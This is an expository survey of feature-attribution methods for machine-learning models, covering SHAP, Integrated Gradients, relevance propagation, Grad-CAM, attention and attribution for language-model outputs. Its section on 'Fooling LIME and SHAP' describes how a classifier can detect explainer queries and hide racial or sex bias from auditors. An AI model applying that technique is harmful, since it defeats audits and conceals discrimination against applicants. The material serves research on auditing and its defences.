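This is the average prediction when no features are known and the prediction itself when all of them are. SHAP scores divide the difference between these two values among the features. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is $k_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, its weight times its distance from the average. In the credit regression described earlier, two late payments get a score of −0.8, the same value the weights gave, so SHAP agrees with the model's own rule on such a model.

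Lundberg and Lee expressed the guarantee as three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the average prediction add up to the prediction, and missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as before. They claimed that only Shapley values have all three properties, and that a symmetry condition was redundant because consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) contains a counterexample to that implication. In the loan example, a rule that always adds income first is another counterexample, because it has all three properties but gives income 10 points and debt 20. The guarantee holds if symmetry is explicitly assumed.

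Computing Shapley values exactly requires the payoffs of all $2^n$ sets of $n$ features. With 30 features and 100 background borrowers to estimate each payoff, that would take over 100 billion runs of the model.

KernelSHAP reduces the cost by using a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, but with these weights:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

$|z'|$ is the number of features switched on. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model on both. In the loan example, the surrogate must give 10% for the empty set, and its two scores must sum to 30. It fits the 20% and 15% cases best by overshooting each by 7.5 points, which gives scores of 17.5 and 12.5 again. LIME gave the same scores with a very wide neighbourhood,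 but the two methods do not generally agree when there are more than two features. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression yields exact Shapley values if it includes every set. In practice, the software samples the sets and returns an estimate.

Permutation sampling uses the definition of the Shapley value as an average over feature orders. For each randomly drawn order, the algorithm switches the features from absent to the applicant's values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. One pass through 30 features takes 31 model runs for one background borrower, and averaging over more orders makes the estimate more precise. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy.

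TreeSHAP avoids sampling sets by using the structure of decision trees. When a branching point tests a known feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights them by the shares of training rows that went each way. It processes all the sets together, so the work grows with the size of the trees instead of with $2^n$. Because of additivity, it can process a thousand boosted trees separately and add up their scores.

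### What counts as an absent feature

People have to choose the payoffs before the axioms can determine how to divide them. A credit model needs a number in every column, so treating income as unknown requires a rule for filling in the income column. Chen and Guo replace an absent feature with a fixed baseline value. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) defines the SHAP score for yes-or-no features by averaging over every possible combination of the absent values. Each choice creates a different game with its own unique Shapley values.

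The main dispute is between the marginal version (also called interventional) and the conditional version:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

$\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The marginal version fills them in with values from any borrowers in the data, while the conditional version uses only borrowers who match the applicant on the known features.

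Suppose a model predicts a risk of 40% for low income and 10% for high income, and doesn't use the postcode. Half of the borrowers have low incomes, and they all live in one postcode, where nobody else lives. A low-income applicant's risk is 15 points above the average of 25%. In the marginal version, income gets all 15 points and the postcode gets none. In the conditional version, knowing the postcode is enough to know the income, so the two features get 7.5 points each. Both results satisfy the axioms. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to the game. The postcode adds something to the conditional game, even though the model never uses it.

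Kumar and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether to credit a feature that cannot affect the output. Merrick and Taly found such credit paradoxical. Adler and colleagues wanted to detect this indirect influence, because it can expose a proxy for a protected characteristic, as when lenders used neighbourhoods to refuse loans to Black Americans. The marginal version seems right for learning what the model computes, and the conditional version for learning what a feature reveals about the prediction.

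Both versions have drawbacks. The marginal version, like permutation importance, runs the model on borrowers who could not exist, so its scores depend partly on how the model extrapolates.

The conditional version requires a model of how the features depend on each other, and its scores change when someone adds a redundant column. Suppose the four default risks in the loan example are conditional averages, and the lender adds a monthly instalment column that exactly copies the debt column. By the formula Kumar and colleagues derive for this case, income's score rises from 17.5 to 20, while debt and the instalment get 5 each. Together the two copies get 10 points, less than the 12.5 debt had alone, though the predictions are the same. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that trivial changes in how a table encodes a feature, such as grouping numbers into bands, can drastically alter attributions.

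One proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A column that merely follows from another then gets a score of zero and no longer changes the other scores. But the analyst needs to know the causal order, and Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation.

The software makes it easy to miss whether a SHAP score uses conditional or marginal averages, so two scores with that name can measure different things about the same prediction. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but assumed that features were independent in order to estimate them, so KernelSHAP computes the marginal version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes this as KernelSHAP's default. Kumar and colleagues classify the original TreeSHAP as conditional, although it cannot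 credit features that the trees never use, and they also list a marginal TreeSHAP.

### High scores for features that could not have changed the output

Even with independent features and exact computation, a large score does not mean that changing the feature would help. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one input, $f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x=1$ gets the highest possible output, 2. The average output is 0, so the input scores +2. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's output, though they might conclude from the score that a higher $x$ would be better.

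In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) attack the method itself, using a classifier with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For an input of four zeros, the output is 0. Changing feature 1 alone leaves the output at 0, whereas changing any one of the other three alone switches it to 1. Yet feature 1 has the Shapley value largest in magnitude, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

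The calculation is correct. When no feature values are known, the classifier outputs 1 for three of the 16 possible inputs. Once feature 1 is known to be 0, it outputs 1 for three of the remaining eight, so learning feature 1 doubles the average output. The Shapley value includes that rise even though feature 1 no longer affects the output once the other three values are known.

Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance using abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output and from which no feature can be left out. In the example, the only such set consists of features 2, 3 and 4. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant to that prediction. They checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant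 feature had the single largest score. Counted by input instead of by function, the figures are about 10% and 0.16%. These percentages treat every function and every input as equally likely, so they are not error rates for models people actually train.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva considered the obvious reply to such counterexamples, that attribution and relevance measure different things. They answered that a score which gives zero to essential features and its largest value to irrelevant ones contradicts the claims people had made for it. Earlier advocates had promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero. That is guaranteed for a feature that never affects the model's output, but not for one that merely doesn't affect the applicant's result. The counterexamples therefore refute this common reading of SHAP scores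 more clearly than they refute the reading of them as shares of a change in the average output.

The attributions here also depend on the choice of game. If a set's payoff is 1 when its values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, the same Shapley formula assigns 0 to feature 1 and one third to each of the other three features. Later in the same line of research, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the counterexamples to numerical predictions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) outlines ways to compute "corrected SHAP scores" but leaves their exact computation to future work.

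### Making a biased model look fair

A dishonest lender can also exploit the impossible borrowers. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier with three parts: a biased model that decides by race or sex alone, a harmless model that uses an unrelated feature, and a detector trained to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP creates. The classifier uses the biased model for real people and the harmless one for altered copies. Because LIME and SHAP mostly query altered copies, their explanations mostly describe the harmless model.

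The researchers tested the attack on three datasets, covering criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), crime in American communities, and German loan applicants. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack moved importance from the sensitive feature to the harmless one.

| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions that match the biased model in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
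| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the LIME attack, the classifier reproduced every biased decision on the test data. In the SHAP attack, the detector misclassified some real people as altered copies, so up to a quarter of the decisions no longer matched the biased model. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless model used two features. The attack then kept the sensitive feature from ranking first in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of community cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this resistance to local accuracy, which tends to spread the scores over several features.

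Changing either method's settings gave little protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well for neighbourhood widths from a fifth of the default to slightly above it, and SHAP remained vulnerable when the auditor used a different number of background records. Using both methods helps somewhat, because classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. *SHLIME* (2025) also attempts to counter the attack.

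A more direct defence is to make the altered copies resemble real records. The attack failed when the detector could not tell the copies from real records well enough. Some conditional versions of SHAP aim to generate realistic samples, but how realistic they are depends on the auditor's model of the data. An auditor who has real records can also skip the attributions and compare the classifier's decisions across racial groups. The attack on LIME leaves those decisions as biased as before, so the comparison would reveal the bias.

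## How are the outputs of deep networks traced to pixels and words?

LIME and SHAP can score any list of units, but an image classifier receives pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, each with three brightness values. Changing one pixel rarely affects the output, because its neighbours contain almost the same information. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a test that covers one part of a photograph at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. As with a deleted word, the output may change because that part is missing or because the altered input is strange. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, consider these two causes hard to separate.

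### Patches instead of pixels

For images, LIME uses superpixels, patches of connected pixels with similar colours, instead of single pixels. A photograph of 50,000 pixels might become 50 patches. *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (2019) represents an image as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each patch that is present. LIME greys out random sets of patches and otherwise works as it does on the words of a text. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and LIME's explanation highlighted the snow.

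A separate algorithm creates the patches using only the image, not the network. The default is Quickshift, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). If one patch contains both fur and snow, it gets a single score, so it's impossible to tell which of the two mattered. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that the automatic patches are unusable when the image is noisy or something partly covers the object. It lets users outline the object, such as a skin lesion or a car, by hand instead. The patches then make sense to the user, but the network may still rely on a different division of the picture.

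### Plain gradients

Gradient methods don't need patches, because one backward pass through the network gives a slope for every pixel. The simplest of them is the saliency map from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which treats the network as a linear model close to the photograph $x_0$:

$$f_c(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, such as "dog". Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour, and the map shows the largest, ignoring sign. A bright spot means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot, not that the pixel produced the score.

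A common variant multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, by analogy with a linear model, where weight times value is an input's contribution. Both versions fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0,t)$$

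The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the slope is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input give the input a score of 0, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. The same problem can occur with a photograph if the network is so sure of "dog" that small changes to the dog's pixels don't affect the output.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

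Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the flat region by collecting slopes all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For a photograph with a black baseline, the software makes a series of copies that brighten from black to the full picture. It computes the gradient at each copy, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's distance from the baseline. In the example above, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

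The exact scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness that Shapley values also have. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and they advise users to check that it is. Permutation sampling for SHAP takes about 10,000 runs of the model to switch on 10,000 pixels one at a time in a single random order.

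Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even with the same baseline. For example, a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs returns 1 when the inputs are 1 and 3. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole 1 to the smaller input, because that input sets the output at every point on the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

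Changing the baseline also changes the scores. For the one-input network at $x=2$, the score is 1 with baseline 0, but 0.5 with baseline 0.5, 0 with baseline 1, and 2 with baseline −1. All four are correct, because each measures the change in output from a different baseline. In an image, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ means that a pixel identical to the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, a beetle's black body therefore scores zero, even if the network recognises the beetle by its blackness. With a white baseline, the body can score, but any white pixels around it score zero.

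Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. For images they suggest a black image, though they note that random noise would also qualify. For text they replace each word's vector with zeros. No word has that vector, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for an unimportant word.

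Using these baselines, the researchers found faults in models. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

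### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and divide it among the neurons of the layer below, then divide each neuron's share among the neurons below that, until they reach the pixels. They call the shares relevance. If neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, it contributes $z_{ij} = x_iw_{ij}$ to the sum $z_j$ that neuron $j$ receives. The basic rule divides the relevance $R_j$ in the same proportions:

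$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Suppose neuron $j$ has a relevance of 2 and receives +3 from one neuron and −1 from another. Those two neurons' shares of the relevance are then +3 and −1. The total stays at 2, except for any relevance the learned constants absorb.

The rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of +3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1 and receive shares of +60 and −58. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares shrink to +30 and −29, but half of the relevance is lost. Another rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user choose how much each kind counts.

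Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints, so different rules can satisfy them and give different scores. For example, in the levelled-off network at $x=2$, the ReLU unit outputs 0, so the network's output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. If the constant keeps its relevance, the input scores 0, as it does with gradient times input. Wang and colleagues report that the two methods are equivalent up to a scaling factor when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. If the rule instead passes the constant's relevance down to the input, which Bach and colleagues allow, the input scores 1.

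Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can produce different scores for two networks that give the same output for every input. This is a defect if the goal is only to learn how the output depends on the input, but less clearly so if the goal is to learn how a particular network reached its output, since the two networks compute it differently.

Relevance propagation also works on text. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies it to document classifiers and scores each part of the input as evidence for or against the chosen topic.

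### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It was made for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the picture it responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the maps $A^k$ of the last such layer, which they expect to combine recognisable content, such as parts of objects, with information about position:

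$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The method weights each map by the average slope of the class score $y^c$ with respect to the map's $Z$ cells. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was only 14 by 14, so each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image.

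On a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the label "cat" and the dog for "dog", while sharper pixel-level gradient methods produced nearly the same map for both labels. Selvaraju and colleagues also drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with boxes drawn by people on ImageNet photos. The network mislabeled 30.4% of the images, and either the label or the box was wrong for 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain gradients. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM finds objects, but not that the network relied on them. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a butterfly picture in which the leaf underneath also contributed to the prediction, and highlighting that leaf would be scored as an error if the map were compared with a box around the butterfly.

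Selvaraju and colleagues got finer detail by multiplying the coarse map by a map from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works backward through the network. The result shows the stripes of a tiger cat. But such sharp pictures can mislead, because guided backpropagation still produces them when researchers scramble much of what the network has learned.

Even an accurate heatmap can mislead someone who is looking for signs of the class. For example, a network might estimate an object's brightness from photographs taken in varying light. An object pixel equals the true brightness plus the lighting, and a background pixel equals the lighting alone, so the network gets the right answer by subtracting the background pixel from the object pixel. Its output has a slope of 1 for the object pixel and −1 for the background pixel, although the background pixel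 by itself carries no information about the object. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists gradients, relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give them weight. The scores are faithful, since the network does use the background, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that dark backgrounds go with bright objects.

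### The dispute over attention weights

Many text models seem to come with an explanation built in. An attention layer gives each token a weight and averages the tokens' activations $h_i$ accordingly:

$$c = \sum_i a_ih_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

A large $a_i$ suggests that token $i$ mattered, but Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that it gives an incomplete picture, because in the recurrent networks of the time, which read text one word at a time, a word could also influence the output through the network's memory.

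Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, using recurrent networks with one attention layer, mostly text classifiers. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and usually found only a weak correlation. They then shuffled the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed, which often hardly changed the output. Finally, they searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that gave almost the same output, and often found some. For example, a review classifier might put most of its weight on "terrible" and give the same verdict with the weight on "the". They concluded against presenting attention weights as the reason for a model's output.

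Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights from the text, so weights inserted by hand for one review do not come from a trained model. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifier needed attention by forcing all the attention weights to be equal. On some datasets it performed about as well as before, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains its predictions. On the others, they trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. The rivals' weights differed to some extent, but this was harder to achieve than changing the weights one review at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the original model's weights to a much simpler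 network that looks at each word without its context. This network performed better with those weights than with equal weights or a rival's.

That last result shows that learned attention contains information about which words are useful for the task. It doesn't show that the weights faithfully explain a particular prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't claim it did. Much of the disagreement is about how much an explanation has to rule out. For someone checking why one review was classified as negative, Jain and Wallace's warning still seems safer to follow.

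### From attention to relevance in transformers

Attention weights are harder to interpret in transformers, which have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. After the first layer, the activations at "late" already include information from other tokens, so a large weight on that position in layer 10 may have little to do with the word "late".

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows this mixing through the layers. It averages the heads of layer $\ell$ into one table $A_\ell$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent what each position keeps of its own activations, and multiplies the tables:

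$$\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac12(A_\ell + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = \tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\tilde A_1$$

In an example with two tokens and two identical layers, token 1 puts 20% of its attention on itself and 80% on token 2, while token 2 puts 60% on token 1 and 40% on itself. Rollout traces 48% of token 1's final activations back to token 1, more than twice the 20% in either layer. But the calculation doesn't use the model's output, so a sentiment classifier gets the same map for "positive" as for "negative".

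*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduced a method whose map depends on the class being explained, unlike rollout's. For each head, the method multiplies the attention weights' relevance by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to those weights. It keeps only the positive products, averages them over the heads, and combines the layers much as rollout does. Because it drops the negative products, the map leaves out evidence against the class.

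AttnLRP, published by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues in 2024, extends relevance propagation to the whole transformer. The older rules assume that a neuron's inputs are multiplied by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text: the attention weights $A$ and the vectors $V$ that they average. For an output $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$ with relevance $R_{jp}$, AttnLRP gives each factor half of each product's share:

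$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{jp}$$

Another rule carries relevance through the step that makes the attention weights add up to 1. The method takes roughly one backward pass and can give negative scores. Its equal split is a convention, much like the Shapley value's equal split of an interaction.

### The impossibility theorem

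*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Better propagation rules cannot remove this limit. Linearity is Shapley's additivity axiom, extended to weighted sums of models.

Three small networks show why such methods can fail. Each outputs 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the input $x=2$.

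| Network | Integrated Gradients score | Slope at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 1 | +0.5 |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | −1 |

SHAP with the same baseline also gives 1 for all three networks. A small increase in $x$ would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third, but the score is the same because completeness makes it depend only on the outputs at the two endpoints. The plain gradient, which failed to credit the input in the first network, is different for each of the three.

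Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general statement about tests. Suppose someone looks only at the scores and decides whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. The test's sensitivity is how often it correctly answers yes, and its specificity is how often it correctly answers no, each measured on the model where it does worst. The theorem implies that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

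Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes at random 70% of the time already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The proof assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that it contains models that behave differently near the input but compensate elsewhere, so that the scores stay the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models such as the loan regression do not, so the theorem does not apply to them. Their slope is the same everywhere, and dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the feature's weight.

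For richer models, the theorem shows that an attribution score alone cannot reliably support three inferences people commonly draw from it. These are how the output responds to small changes in an input, whether the model depends on a suspicious input such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, and whether changing an input would get a rejected applicant accepted. This is a worst-case result over a class of models, so it does not give an error rate for the networks people train. However, a user who has only the scores cannot tell whether a particular network is one of the bad cases. The scores are still, by definition, shares of the difference between the output and the baseline output.

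Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether the stamp on an X-ray affects the diagnosis, an analyst can replace it with a hundred random stamps and count how often the diagnosis changes. If at least 5% of the possible replacements would change the diagnosis, the chance that the hundred include one of them is at least 99.4%. The result applies only to that X-ray and that kind of change, and a hundred random trials will probably miss an effect that only one replacement in a million produces.

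## Can attribution methods explain what a large language model writes?

Swapping the stamp on an X-ray a hundred times works as a test because each run returns one of a few diagnoses. A language model that reads a loan application writes a letter, and may word it differently if run again on the same application. People can still compute attributions for the letter, but they first have to choose how to divide the application into units, how to remove those units, and what number will represent the letter. Every run also takes computing time.

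### Units and removal

Scores for single tokens are hard to interpret, and a ten-page contract has several thousand tokens. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead divide the text by grammar, so each score can apply to a paragraph, sentence, phrase or word.

Users can also exclude text from scoring, such as the fixed instructions that a lender puts before every application. This text stays in the prompt in every run. If the instructions include a rule to refuse anyone with a late payment, the method attributes the resulting refusal to the late payment and none of it to the rule.

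Blacking out part of a photograph leaves an unnatural image, whereas deleting a sentence from a prompt usually leaves readable text. But the model may still react to the gap. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model is asked where the singer Beyoncé was born. When the sentence giving her birthplace is deleted, the model answers that the context doesn't say. That reaction is informative, because the sentence was the source of the answer. A similar reaction could mislead in a loan application. If the model refuses the loan whenever the applicant's income is missing, even a low income will seem to count in the applicant's favour.

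Chen and Guo replace a phrase with a neutral one instead of deleting it. They tested this on FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1 but doesn't generate text. A sentence about strong quarterly earnings scored about 0.94, and its neutral version scored about −0.04. The method attributed 0.95 of the difference to the word "strong". It needs a neutral replacement for each phrase, which can be hard to find. For example, "no late payments" isn't a neutral replacement for "two late payments", because it is good news about a borrower.

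### A number for a letter

If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the analyst can keep the original answer $y$ fixed and measure how likely the model is to write it after reading an altered prompt $x$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the logarithms over the answer's $\ell$ tokens:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Suppose the answer is "not approved", and deleting the sentence about late payments lowers the probability of "not" from 0.8 to 0.2. The probability of "approved" after "not" stays at 0.9. The average log probability falls from −0.16 to −0.86, so the sentence scores about 0.69. The whole score comes from the first token, because once "not" is in the text, the second token no longer depends on the late payments. In a long letter, most tokens follow from earlier ones in this way, and averaging over them reduces the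 decisive word's effect on the score.

Many companies provide only the text their models write. The analyst can then have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original answer, for instance by turning both into vectors and comparing their directions. Two letters that differ only in the word "not" may be rated very similar, although one grants the loan and the other refuses it.

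The choice of number affects the explanation considerably. In a test on news summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the units of each article by six measures. The rankings from two of the text-similarity measures had a correlation of 0.91, but those from the fixed-answer measure had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the others. The researchers recommend the fixed-answer measure when probabilities are available, because its rankings also did well when judged by the other measures. In their survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, however, 57% thought a text-similarity measure explained the summaries better, and 35% preferred the fixed-answer measure.

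Some readers only want to know where one word of the answer came from, such as a year or a drug name. *TokenShapley* by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) scores each token of the source text for its contribution to one token of the answer. It stores every source token with a vector for the words before it, finds the stored entries that best match the words before the answer's token, and predicts that token by a vote among them. Exact Shapley values for this vote take little computation, but they describe only the vote, and the language model may have produced the word in some other way.

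### When the same prompt gives different answers

Most language models choose their tokens partly at random, but the Shapley value assumes that each set of units has one fixed payoff. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which of the Shapley value's guarantees still hold under this randomness. Completeness, which the paper calls efficiency, is no longer guaranteed. In the earlier loan example, the predicted default risk was 10% at the baseline, 20% with low income, 15% with high debt and 40% with both. Suppose a language model writes these figures, and a second run on low income alone returns 24% instead of 20%. The calculation uses the low-income payoff twice, once to credit income and once to credit debt. If it uses 20% for income and 24% for debt, income scores 17.5 points and debt 10.5, which add up to 28 points instead of 30.

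Saving each answer and reusing it makes the scores add up again. If the saved value for low income is 24%, income scores 19.5 and debt 10.5. If the other run had been saved, the scores would have been 17.5 and 12.5. Naudot and colleagues warn that saved answers make a model look less random than it is. They also note that averaging several runs per prompt makes the scores more stable but doesn't make them add up exactly, though the gap should shrink as the number of runs grows.

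Symmetry and the dummy axiom still hold, but in a weak form. As Naudot and colleagues state it, the dummy axiom gives a unit a score of zero if adding it never changes the observed payoff. A word with no real effect on the model's output will rarely meet this condition, because the runs with and without it differ by chance. It will therefore usually get a small nonzero score, whether or not the software saves the answers.

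The table shows the costs for a prompt with ten units.

| Method | Runs of the model | Scores add up exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new run each time | 10,240 | No |
| Shapley value, saved answers | 1,024 | Yes |
| Shapley value within a sliding window of three units | 64 | No |
| Removing one unit at a time | 11 | No |

Naudot and colleagues tried these methods on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, by asking it for diagnoses based on lists of symptoms. The saved-answer scores stayed closest to the full Shapley values, and the scores from removing one symptom at a time varied most. The full Shapley values also came from random runs, so even a perfect method would not have matched them exactly.

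### Coarse units first, then finer ones

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the number of runs with a method called MExGen. It first scores large units, such as sentences. It then rescales the scores, picks the few highest that pass a threshold, splits those units into phrases or words, and scores the mixed list again. For an application with ten sentences of 30 words each, removing one sentence at a time takes ten runs. If two sentences are then split into words, the new list has 68 units, so the total is 78 runs, compared with 300 for removing each word separately. However, a sentence with one phrase that favors the applicant and one that counts against them can score close to zero, so MExGen may never examine its phrases.

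MExGen can use different scoring rules. One is a version of LIME that takes only five or ten runs per unit and removes only a few units at once, so the altered prompts stay close to the original. Another is a version of the Shapley value that considers only neighbouring units.

To test the rankings, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked units until a fifth of the text was gone, measuring how much the output changed as they went. MExGen beat a SHAP method designed for text in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about a passage, for example, the two main versions of MExGen scored 56.4 and 57.0, and the SHAP method scored 38.5. Scoring units by removing one at a time always came within about a tenth of the best version's result, so the more elaborate rules added little by this measure. The test checks only the order of the units, not the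 sizes of their scores.

### Random omissions and interactions

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, fits a linear surrogate to the model's response, as Xiao and colleagues describe. The software splits the context into sentences and leaves out a random selection in each run. It then measures the probability $p$ of the original answer and fits

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + \dots + w_nv_n$$

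where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. The fit includes a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. If only a few sentences matter, a few dozen runs can be enough to find them, even in a context of hundreds of sentences. About half of the sentences are missing in a typical run, so the weights describe the model's behaviour over a much wider range of prompts than MExGen's do.

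Like Shapley values, the weights of a linear surrogate don't show how units work together. Suppose the original answer needs two sentences, one that names a book's author and one that gives the author's birthplace, so the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit over all four combinations gives each sentence a weight of 0.5. If instead both sentences state the birthplace, either is enough, and each again gets a weight of 0.5. The weights are the same even though removing just one sentence would destroy the answer only in the first case.

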